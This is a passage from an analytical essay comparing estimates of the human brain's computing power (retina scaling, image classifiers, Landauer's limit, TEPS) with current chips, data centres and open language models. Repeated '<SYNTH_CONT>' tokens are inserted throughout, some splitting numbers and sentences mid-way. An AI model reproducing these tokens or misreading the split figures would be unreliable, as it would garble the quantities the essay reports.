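Moravec's result depends on the brain being 100,000 times as large as the retina, which requires a very small retina. Rahul Sarpeshkar, the engineer whose synapse estimates Carlsmith also uses, gives the retina an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, so its volume is 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain is then only about 4,000 times as large, which lowers Moravec's result to 4 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

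Volume may not be the right basis either. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the 1980s he scaled up the same 10<sup>9</sup> operations by number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He later preferred to scale by volume because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who later worked on brain emulation, objected that the retina and brain differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

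The starting figure of 10<sup>9</sup> may also be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adjusts to light levels that vary a billionfold over a day, and suppresses vision while the eyes jump. Ten images per second may be too few, since people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second.

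Newer models are built to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, and they need far more computation. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on recordings from salamanders watching natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the retina's own reliability. The network needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. Adding a cell adds computation only in the last layer, so the computation per cell falls from about 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s when ten cells share the network to 10<sup>7</sup> when 2,500 do. Carlsmith uses the lower figure, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s for a retina with a million ganglion cells. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, gives 10<sup>14</sup> if each cell needs its own copy.

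The table shows how Carlsmith scales up all three figures.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10<sup>9</sup> | From the salamander network's 10<sup>13</sup> | From the primate network's 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> |
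| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

The results range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. That is eight orders of magnitude, twice the span of Carlsmith's estimates based on cells and synapses. The largest differences come from how the retina's job is defined. A program that detects edges needs 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second, while one that predicts every spike needs at least 10,000 times as many.

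The true requirement is probably nearer the low end. Carlsmith points out that an image classifier, a network that names the main object in a picture, takes in about 60 times as many numbers as the salamander network but needs only half the computation. The classifier must do some edge detection, as well as much that the retina doesn't do. So the salamander network is probably much larger than it needs to be, and Carlsmith treats these high figures as only weak evidence.

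The retina also may not be typical of the brain. It probably learns less than the cortex does, its cells have fewer connections, and signals mostly flow through it in one direction, while the cortex has many loops. These differences suggest that Moravec's figure is too low. He replied that vision is so important for survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several of the retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, and one, Markus Meister, said it was not particularly simplistic compared with other circuits.

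#### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil took a similar route in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but started from models of the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and of the cerebellum. The auditory model performed much as people do on the listening tests psychologists give them, and the cerebellum model did the same on tests of skill learning. Kurzweil scaled up from the computing these models used and estimated the whole brain at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is 20 to 200 times less than his 1999 estimate from multiplying synapses by signals.

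Like Moravec's edge detectors, these models may do only part of what the brain region does, even if they pass a test. Kurzweil himself said that the results didn't prove the auditory model perfect. The cerebellum is also an awkward basis for estimating the whole brain, because so many of its neurons are simple granule cells.

### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

By 2020, forecasters could compare the brain with artificial networks that did something much closer to seeing. In the usual test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, a program sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. A network called EfficientNet-B2 includes the right label among its five guesses about 95% of the time, and one person who took the test scored 94.9%. The network needs about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture. People can recognise around ten images per second, so the network would need about 10<sup>10</sup>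 FLOP/s to match that speed.

These networks also resemble the visual cortex internally. Some of their early units respond to lines and edges at particular angles, as neurons do in V1, the area where visual signals first reach the cortex. In monkeys, networks trained only to classify images explain about half of the predictable variation in the firing of V1 neurons. Researchers have also used a network to design images that make neurons in V4, another visual area, fire faster than natural images do. This resemblance makes it more reasonable to say that a network does part of what the visual cortex does.

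To get from there to a whole brain, Carlsmith needs two more numbers. One is the share *s* of the brain's capacity that goes to recognising images. The other is the factor *k* by which the network's computation would have to grow before it recognised images as well as a person:

$$F = \frac{10^{10} \times k}{s}$$

| | Share of visual cortex used | Share of whole brain, *s* | Growth needed, *k* | FLOP/s for the brain |
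|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

No one has measured either number. Carlsmith calls them "very made-up".

The share *s* is hard even to define, because no piece of the visual cortex only recognises images. In mice, activity in V1 also varies with the animal's movements and where it believes it is in a virtual maze. V1 also fills in missing parts of a moving pattern, and its neurons keep learning, whereas a classifier stops learning once its training is finished.

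Recordings offer a loose way to estimate the share. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys. The picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and in those it explained 28% on average. The networks accounted for about half of that 28%, so they explain roughly 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7%, of the activity in V1. Carlsmith uses 1% in his high estimate to be cautious. But a network that explains 7% of a region's activity doesn't necessarily do 7% of its work. He compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, which may have no sensible answer, not even a very small fraction.

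The growth factor *k* is just as uncertain. A factor of 10 roughly allows for the eye's finer resolution, since the optic nerve has about a million fibres while the network takes in 150,000 numbers. A factor of 100 covers a bigger network that performs better on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in less predictable settings, where earlier programs did 40 to 45% worse than on other tests. Carlsmith says he basically made up the factor of 1,000. People can also distinguish far more than 1,000 kinds of object, with one generous estimate at 30,000, and finding several objects in one picture seems to need more computation than naming the main one.

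Carlsmith gives this method less weight than the estimate from cells and synapses, because the network may do only a small part of the visual cortex's job and other regions may work differently. He still takes it as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low. That seems about right. If 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s were far too little for a brain, it would be surprising that a network using a ten-millionth of that could name objects in photographs nearly as well as people.

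K. Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI tasks with the brain's work on similar ones. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more than the brain's basic functional capacity. His comparisons depend on the same kind of guess about how much of the brain a narrow task uses.

### What the brain's energy supply allows

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the heat a device must give off when it erases information. The method requires no theory of what any brain region does.

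A bit can be 0 or 1. If a device resets it to 0 whatever it held before, two possible states become one, and nobody can tell from the result which it was. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total disorder of the bit and its surroundings to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, and they do so by taking up heat. At temperature *T*, measured from absolute zero, the least possible heat per bit is

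$$E = k_B T \ln 2,$$

where *k<sub>B</sub>* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per degree, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Body temperature is 310 degrees above absolute zero, so

$$E = 1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.693 \approx 3 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{joules}.$$

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. If all of that went into erasing bits at the minimum cost, the brain could erase

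$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}\ \text{bits per second}.$$

#### From erased bits to FLOP

To conclude from this limit that 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to match a brain, one has to assume that a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Landauer's principle doesn't imply this assumption. It looks generous, because a FLOP is made up of many simpler logical steps, and a brain that used all its energy to erase bits, with the minimum possible energy for each, would be extremely efficient. But the assumption could still fail in at least two ways.

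One exception is reversible computing, because Landauer's principle applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so a 0 doesn't reveal which pair produced it. A gate that flips one bit whenever a second bit is 1, and outputs both, loses nothing, since applying it again restores the inputs. In principle, a machine could do any computation with reversible steps, and Landauer's principle would set no minimum energy for them. A brain that worked this way could do far more than 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on 20 watts.

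Neurons don't look like reversible devices. A neuron receives signals at thousands of synapses and either fires or doesn't, so its output isn't enough to recover its inputs. A reversible machine also has to keep its intermediate results or undo them step by step, which would be hard with parts as noisy as neurons.

The other problem is that a physical process may do in one step what takes a digital computer many steps. Sarpeshkar gives addition as an example. In an analogue circuit, two currents add when they meet in a wire, whereas a digital chip needs many transistors to add two 8-bit numbers. If the brain relies heavily on such processes, a computer might need many FLOP for each bit the brain erases. This seems the more serious problem for brains, because it doesn't require assuming that neurons avoid losing information.

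Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computing power than this bound, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. He was persuaded partly by arguments that don't rely directly on Landauer's principle. Several of the experts he consulted, though not all, were quite confident in those arguments.

#### What the bound excludes

If the bound holds, matching what a brain can do would not require as much detail as some of the largest estimates assume. A model with ion channels along every branch of every neuron would need about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s, over a hundred times the bound, and one that followed the cell's metabolism would need about 10<sup>25</sup>. The bound does allow for the deep network that imitates a single neuron, since 10<sup>11</sup> copies of it would need 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

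If real brains use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum energy, as Laughlin and colleagues estimated, the figure falls to between 7 × 10<sup>13</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>16</sup>, still assuming one FLOP per bit. That is close to Carlsmith's main range, but it is an estimate and no longer a limit. Some biological processes are much more efficient. Kempes and colleagues calculated in 2017 that the machinery cells use to build proteins comes within about a factor of ten of the Landauer minimum.

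Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* (1989) also uses energy to set a limit, but starts from the energy that nerve impulses actually use. It allows 10 of the brain's 25 watts for useful computation. Moving an impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, as much as erasing 1.7 million bits at the Landauer minimum, so all the impulses in a brain can together travel at most 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> millimetres per second. Converting this distance into a number of operations requires knowing how far apart the synapses are. If an impulse met one every tenth of a millimetre, for example, the limit would be 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> signals per second. This limit is much tighter than the one from Landauer's principle, but it applies only to signals that travel as impulses and leaves out any computing inside the dendrites.

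### Counting signals instead of operations

Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic, so engineers also rate supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The test builds a huge random network of points joined by links, called edges. The computer starts at one point and follows links outwards until it has found every point it can reach. Its score is the number of links it follows per second, which depends mostly on how fast it can fetch data from memory and pass it between processors.

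A brain can't take the test, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the points and synapses as the links, and counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one link followed:

$$(1.8\ \text{to}\ 3.2) \times 10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times (0.1\ \text{to}\ 2)\ \text{spikes per second} = (0.18\ \text{to}\ 6.4) \times 10^{14}\ \text{TEPS}.$$

The best machine on the November 2014 list, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, scored nearly 2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> TEPS. On this measure, the brain was between slightly slower than Sequoia and 27 times as fast. A billion TEPS cost about 26 cents an hour at the time, so matching a brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

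AI Impacts measures communication partly because counting spikes is easier than deciding how many operations a neuron performs. The group also thinks communication may be what limits the brain, which by its rough estimate uses at least a tenth of its energy to send signals. The group's *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* argues that if communication is the bottleneck, it is especially important to know when computers will match the brain at communication.

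The comparison leaves out all signalling inside neurons and assumes that a spike carries no more information than one step in the test, though a spike's exact timing may matter. The largest test networks have about twenty times as many points as a brain has neurons, but each point averages 32 links, compared with several thousand for a neuron. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, because the work depends mainly on the total number of links. The test's random links should also be harder to follow than the many short, local ones in a brain.

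A more cautious reading of the same figures is that they give the least communication a computer would need to simulate a brain's neurons firing and signalling through their synapses. A machine that matched the brain in another way might need less.

AI Impacts also converts its TEPS estimate into FLOP/s. In eight supercomputers, TEPS and FLOP/s rose roughly together, at about 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform 0.9 to 34 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. AI Impacts says it did not investigate how similar the brain's ratio is likely to be. There is little reason to expect it to be the same, because the supercomputers' ratio reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic and communication in machines built largely for scientific calculation. The conversion amounts to allowing about 500 FLOP for every spike that arrives at a synapse, five times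 Carlsmith's maximum for the effect of a spike.

### The methods compared

In the table, "enough" means that the estimated amount of computing should suffice if the method's assumptions hold. "Rough match" means that the estimate comes from comparing the brain with existing machines or programs, which doesn't show that the amount is sufficient or necessary.

| Method | Main input | Result (FLOP/s or similar operations per second, except where marked) | Kind of claim | Weakest step |
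|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells and synapses (Carlsmith) | Synapses, firing rate, FLOP per spike | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> | Enough | How much detail a neuron model needs |
| Retina, edges and motion (Moravec) | 10<sup>9</sup> for the retina, times 100,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Rough match | Treating the retina as typical, and scaling by volume |
| Retina, predicting spikes | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> for the retina, times 1,000 to 1 million | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> | Enough, if the networks are accurate | Extending small networks to a whole retina |
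| Auditory cortex and cerebellum (Kurzweil) | Computing used by models of each | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | Rough match | Whether the models do the whole job |
| Visual cortex | 10<sup>10</sup> for an image classifier | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Rough match | The share of the brain that the classifier replaces |
| Energy and Landauer's principle | 20 watts, 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit | 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> | Upper bound | One FLOP per erased bit |
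| Energy and nerve impulses (Merkle) | 10 watts, 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules per millimetre | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> millimetres of travel per second | Upper bound on signals | The distance between synapses |
| Communication (AI Impacts) | Synapses, firing rate | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> TEPS | Rough match | Treating a spike as one step in the test |
| Communication, converted (AI Impacts) | The same, and the ratio in eight supercomputers | 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | Rough match | Applying that ratio to a brain |

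Many of these results fall between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>, a much narrower range than the 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> covered by the published estimates AI Impacts lists. Much of this agreement isn't independent, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The communication estimate most clearly relies on the same brain data as estimates that start from neurons. AI Impacts calls communication a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation, and it does measure a different capacity of the machine. But to estimate the brain's communication, AI Impacts multiplies the number of synapses by the firing rate, as Carlsmith does before he decides how many FLOP each spike needs. If neurons fire ten times as often as both assume, both estimates are ten times too low. Scaling up from the retina by synapses or neurons also relies on the same counts.

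The visual-cortex estimate uses different evidence, but its result depends mostly on two guesses. Other reasonable guesses could have changed it by several orders of magnitude, so its overlap with Carlsmith's main range means little. Landauer's principle gives an independent result, because it uses only the brain's power consumption, its temperature and a law of physics. It can rule out very high figures, but almost any estimate below 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> is consistent with it, so it doesn't support any particular lower figure.

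That leaves Moravec's and Kurzweil's comparisons as the best independent support for Carlsmith's range. They start from programs that do part of the brain's work, so their starting figures don't depend on firing rates or FLOP per spike. They are less convincing because the answer depends so much on the choice of scaling factor. Scaling Moravec's 10<sup>9</sup> operations for the retina up to the whole brain can give anything from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, and the low end is below Carlsmith's range.

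## How do today's chips and AI models compare with a brain?

Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The V100, his example of a chip in 2020, performs a tenth of that. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, now lists its Rubin data-centre chip at 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. But that chip only has enough memory to represent a small fraction of the brain's synapses.

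### Speed depends on precision

Storing a number in more bits makes it more exact, but multiplying longer numbers takes more transistors, so a chip performs fewer such operations each second. Rubin handles 4-bit numbers 270 times as fast as the 32-bit numbers used in a standard FLOP. The table divides Rubin's speed at each precision by the low, central and high estimates for a brain.

| Bits per number | Rubin's FLOP/s | Brains at 10<sup>13</sup> | Brains at 10<sup>15</sup> | Brains at 10<sup>17</sup> |
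|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 13 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| 16 | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.75 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 1,750 | 17.5 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 3.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3,500 | 35 | 0.35 |

If 8-bit numbers are precise enough for synapses, as Carlsmith guesses, six chips are enough to reach the top of his range. With 32-bit numbers, it takes eight chips to reach 10<sup>15</sup> and about 770 to reach 10<sup>17</sup>. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out that lower precision also makes each operation less useful, because models get worse as their numbers become less precise.

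These are peak speeds, and real programs reach only part of them. NVIDIA also advertises 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> for running finished models with 4-bit numbers, but marks that figure "sparse", which usually means that it includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

### Storing the synapses

Rubin has 288 gigabytes of fast memory. If storing each synapse's strength takes one byte (eight bits), 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take 100 terabytes and fill about 350 chips, and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses would fill 3,500. The 350 chips needed to hold the smaller number of synapses would together perform 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> 8-bit operations per second, which is six thousand times Carlsmith's central figure.

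In a brain simulation, the wiring may take more memory than the synapse strengths. The simulation has to record which neuron each synapse leads to, and identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, while a synapse's strength seems to hold only 4.7 bits or so. Storing the strengths and full addresses of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses would take about 520 terabytes. Most connections in a brain are short, so a good encoding could shorten the addresses. Ordinary artificial networks mostly don't need to store addresses, because their units connect in a regular pattern and a parameter's position in the table shows which units it connects.

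A chip's speed is also limited by its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can fetch from memory per second. Rubin can fetch 19.2 terabytes per second, so reading its whole memory once takes 15 milliseconds. On chips with full memories, a simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond would therefore run at least 15 times slower than real time, however fast the chips multiply.

Bandwidth matters much less if the program reads a synapse only when a spike arrives. The whole brain then needs 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> reads per second. At one byte each, between one and 52 chips could supply them, and the machine already needs 350 for storage. (In practice memory delivers data in blocks, so scattered reads waste much of the bandwidth.)

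Traffic between the chips may be a more serious obstacle. If each neuron's synapses are scattered across the whole machine, every chip has to receive every spike in the brain. At five bytes per spike and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second, each chip would receive 43 to 430 gigabytes per second. Rubin's links to chips in the same rack carry 3 terabytes per second, but its connection to other racks carries only 450 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. The highest spike rate would overload that connection unless the program sent one copy of each spike to each rack and distributed it there.

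AI chips suit programs that use each stored number many times. To keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy, Rubin must perform about 900 operations for every byte it fetches. Language models can approach this ratio by applying each parameter to text from many users at once. Carlsmith estimates that a spike at a synapse takes 1 to 100 operations, and the next spike may not arrive for seconds, so a program that worked like a brain would leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

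### Large clusters

NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips, 12 petabytes of fast memory and 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 8 bits. That is the computing power of 700,000 brains if a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 7,000 brains if it does 10<sup>17</sup>. The data centre's memory could hold the synaptic strengths of only 12 to 120 brains, but it would fit the 10 petabytes of weights that Izhikevich could not store in the 2000s.

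Companies already run larger sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives two different rankings of the largest. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, at 946. Epoch's overview of data centres puts Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts. Depending on the ranking, the largest site draws about as much power as 50 to 60 million human brains.

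Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* compares different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of an NVIDIA H100 chip, about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second, which is also about Carlsmith's central figure for one brain. The largest site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would now have more than a million.

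### Operations per joule

Dividing FLOP/s by watts gives the number of operations a machine performs per joule. The brain uses 20 watts. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre works out at 2,500 watts per Rubin chip, including each chip's share of the power for other equipment.

| | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Brain, at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Brain, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
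| Brain, at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> |

Whether brains are vastly more efficient than computers, as people often say, depends on which of Carlsmith's estimates is used. With 8-bit arithmetic, the brain is about 700 times as efficient as the chip under the highest estimate and seven times under the central one, but the chip is 14 times as efficient under the lowest. Since these estimates are for matching a brain, it is safer to treat the results only as the electricity a matching machine would need for its arithmetic: 1.4 watts for 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, 140 watts for 10<sup>15</sup> and 14 kilowatts for 10<sup>17</sup>. If the machine also had to keep 100 terabytes of synapse data in fast memory, it would need 350 chips, which would draw up to 875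 kilowatts.

Recent gains in efficiency have come largely from using numbers with fewer bits. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. Rubin needs only slightly less, 625 watts, for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic, but its advantage is much larger at 8 and 4 bits.

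### Is a parameter like a synapse?

A parameter and a synapse both set how strongly one unit affects another, and they may also hold similar amounts of information. The French company Mistral planned to release its Large 4 model in versions with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Four bits is close to the 4.7 bits estimated for a synapse.

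Brains still have far more synapses than these models have parameters. Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. A human brain has about 36 to 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3 has parameters.

This count ignores how often each part is used. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and reuses the same parameters for every token. If it generates 93 tokens a second for one user, a parameter involved in every step is used 93 times a second for that user, and the same copy also serves other users. A synapse receives a spike about once a second or less, and serves one brain.

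A synapse is also tied to one place. The visual system needs separate circuits to detect edges in each patch of the retina, whereas many image networks store one edge detector and apply it across the whole picture. The brain may therefore need thousands of synapses to do what a network does with a few parameters.

However, a parameter has none of a synapse's randomness or timing, and it stays fixed while a language model runs. Intermediate results from the current conversation are stored separately, and this store grows with the length of the text.

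### How much memory does human-level ability need?

The brain's synapses could hold 59 to 590 terabytes at 4.7 bits each. A popular figure of 2.5 petabytes would require each of 86 trillion synapses to hold about 29 bytes, roughly 50 times the 4.7-bit estimate. AI engineers and researchers disagree about how much of this capacity a machine would have to match.

Some people assume that a machine matching the brain must store roughly every synapse. Any synapse may receive a spike in the next few milliseconds, so a machine that works in real time can't keep most of them on a slow disk. With 1,000 synapses for each of 86 billion neurons and one byte per synapse, it needs 86 terabytes of fast memory, about as much as 300 Rubin chips have.

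Others think this overstates the memory needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because synapses compute as well as store. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to hold it, while a computer can store the fact once and look it up. A dendrite may respond only when about ten neighbouring synapses receive spikes together, so those ten would act as one connection. The brain also needs spares, since synapses fail and neurons die. If these factors reduced the requirement a thousandfold, 86 gigabytes would be enough, which would fit on one chip.

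Nobody has measured any of these savings. The low estimates also rely on how much language models do with a few hundred gigabytes, which comes close to assuming the answer, because the abilities these models lack may be the ones that need more memory. Spare capacity could also be useful, since large networks often learn more from a given set of examples than small ones do, and people learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Defenders of the low figures reply that if a network could shrink to a thousandth of its size, engineers could probably find a way to train it at that size. They may be right, but they are guessing about methods that don't exist yet.

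Feats of human memory don't settle how chips compare with brains. Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory for books, may have memorised gigabytes of text, but that would fill only a small part of one Rubin chip's memory.

Recent open models, whose makers publish the parameters, offer some evidence. The table uses sizes and scores from Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The score is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. "Active" parameters are those the model uses for any one token, and the last column is calculated at two FLOP per active parameter.

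| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 46 | 8 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 44 | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 42 | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 38 | 10<sup>11</sup> |
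| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 36 | 10<sup>11</sup> |

GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than two models that are three and five times its size, and comes within two points of one almost nine times its size. At 8 bits per parameter, it takes up 320 gigabytes, slightly more than one Rubin chip holds. So for the kinds of work these tests cover, a machine needs far less than 100 terabytes to perform at this level. The comparison is weaker evidence about the benefits of size, because the companies trained their models on different data and with different methods. It also doesn't cover abilities that all five models lack.

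### One model's arithmetic

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts of which only a few work on each token. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that 4 of its 128 experts and one shared expert take part in each step. This is why the model has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists the preview version at 93 tokens per second. Using the lower count of active parameters,

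$$2 \times 4.9 \times 10^{10} \times 93 \approx 9 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

That is just below the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about a hundredth of his central figure. The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about the same. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives it 49 billion active parameters and a speed of 78.1 tokens per second, which works out to 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. The calculation leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which can add a lot when the text is long.

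One conversation with Large 4 thus needs only about a two-thousandth of a Rubin chip's 8-bit arithmetic capacity, but holding the model takes four such chips. Bandwidth also limits speed. For a single user, a machine must fetch about 49 gigabytes of parameters for each token, and one chip's bandwidth allows this about 390 times a second. At that rate, the chip would use only 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity, so companies serve many users at once.

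At Rubin's peak 8-bit efficiency, a model uses 0.014 joules per token, or 0.14 if the chip reaches only a tenth of its peak. A person typing 40 words a minute produces a little under one token per second, and their brain uses about 23 joules per token. Even by the higher figure for the chip, the brain uses more than a hundred times as much energy per token, though it is also processing vision and controlling breathing and movement. A model may also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a short answer, which raises the energy it uses per answer.

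The model's implications for the brain estimates depend on what it can do. Mistral AI calls Large 4 fluent in more than 160 languages. According to Tom's Hardware, Mistral says that it solves 93% of a set of 40 challenges from security competitions, and independent testers gave it 82% on one test of finding and exploiting software flaws. But it scored only 16% on another security test and 27% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. For any task that it does as well as a person, 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s is enough, and if the brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> for the same task, it uses more computing power than the task requires.

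This doesn't show that 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s would be enough for everything a brain does. Large 4 takes in text and images, but it has no body to control, and its parameters don't change when someone corrects it. Running a hundred copies at once would use about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but it wouldn't enable the model to control a body or learn permanently from corrections. This suggests that the model lacks suitable training or design, not just computing power. A single network with a hundred times as many active parameters might still do things that a hundred copies can't, so more computing may also be needed.

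Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the leading closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because their developers don't publish the models' sizes.

### From world compute to digital minds

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, which Derek Shiller of the research group Rethink Priorities published in January 2026, uses Carlsmith's figure to ask how many "digital minds" the world's chips could run. Shiller means AI systems with observable traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence, whether or not they are conscious. His calculation is

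$$\text{minds} = \frac{\text{world FLOP/s} \times \text{share used for minds}}{\text{FLOP/s per mind}}.$$

He starts from 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s of AI computing in 2025, which grows to 6.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> by 2030 in his moderate scenario. If 0.01% of the 2030 total runs digital minds and each needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, about 62,000 could run at once. If each needs only as much as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, uses to write 100 tokens a second, 44 million could run at once.

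Published estimates support the starting figure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* later counted 20.2 million sold through 2025. The later count equals about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s per brain, that is 20 million brains, or one for every 400 people alive. Carlsmith's lowest and highest figures per brain would give 2 billion and 200,000 brains, respectively.

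Shiller's growth rates look low. World compute grows about 2.2-fold a year until 2030 in his moderate scenario and 2.4-fold in his most optimistic one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it tripled every year until 2030, the total would be five times that of the moderate scenario, though five more years of tripling may not be affordable.

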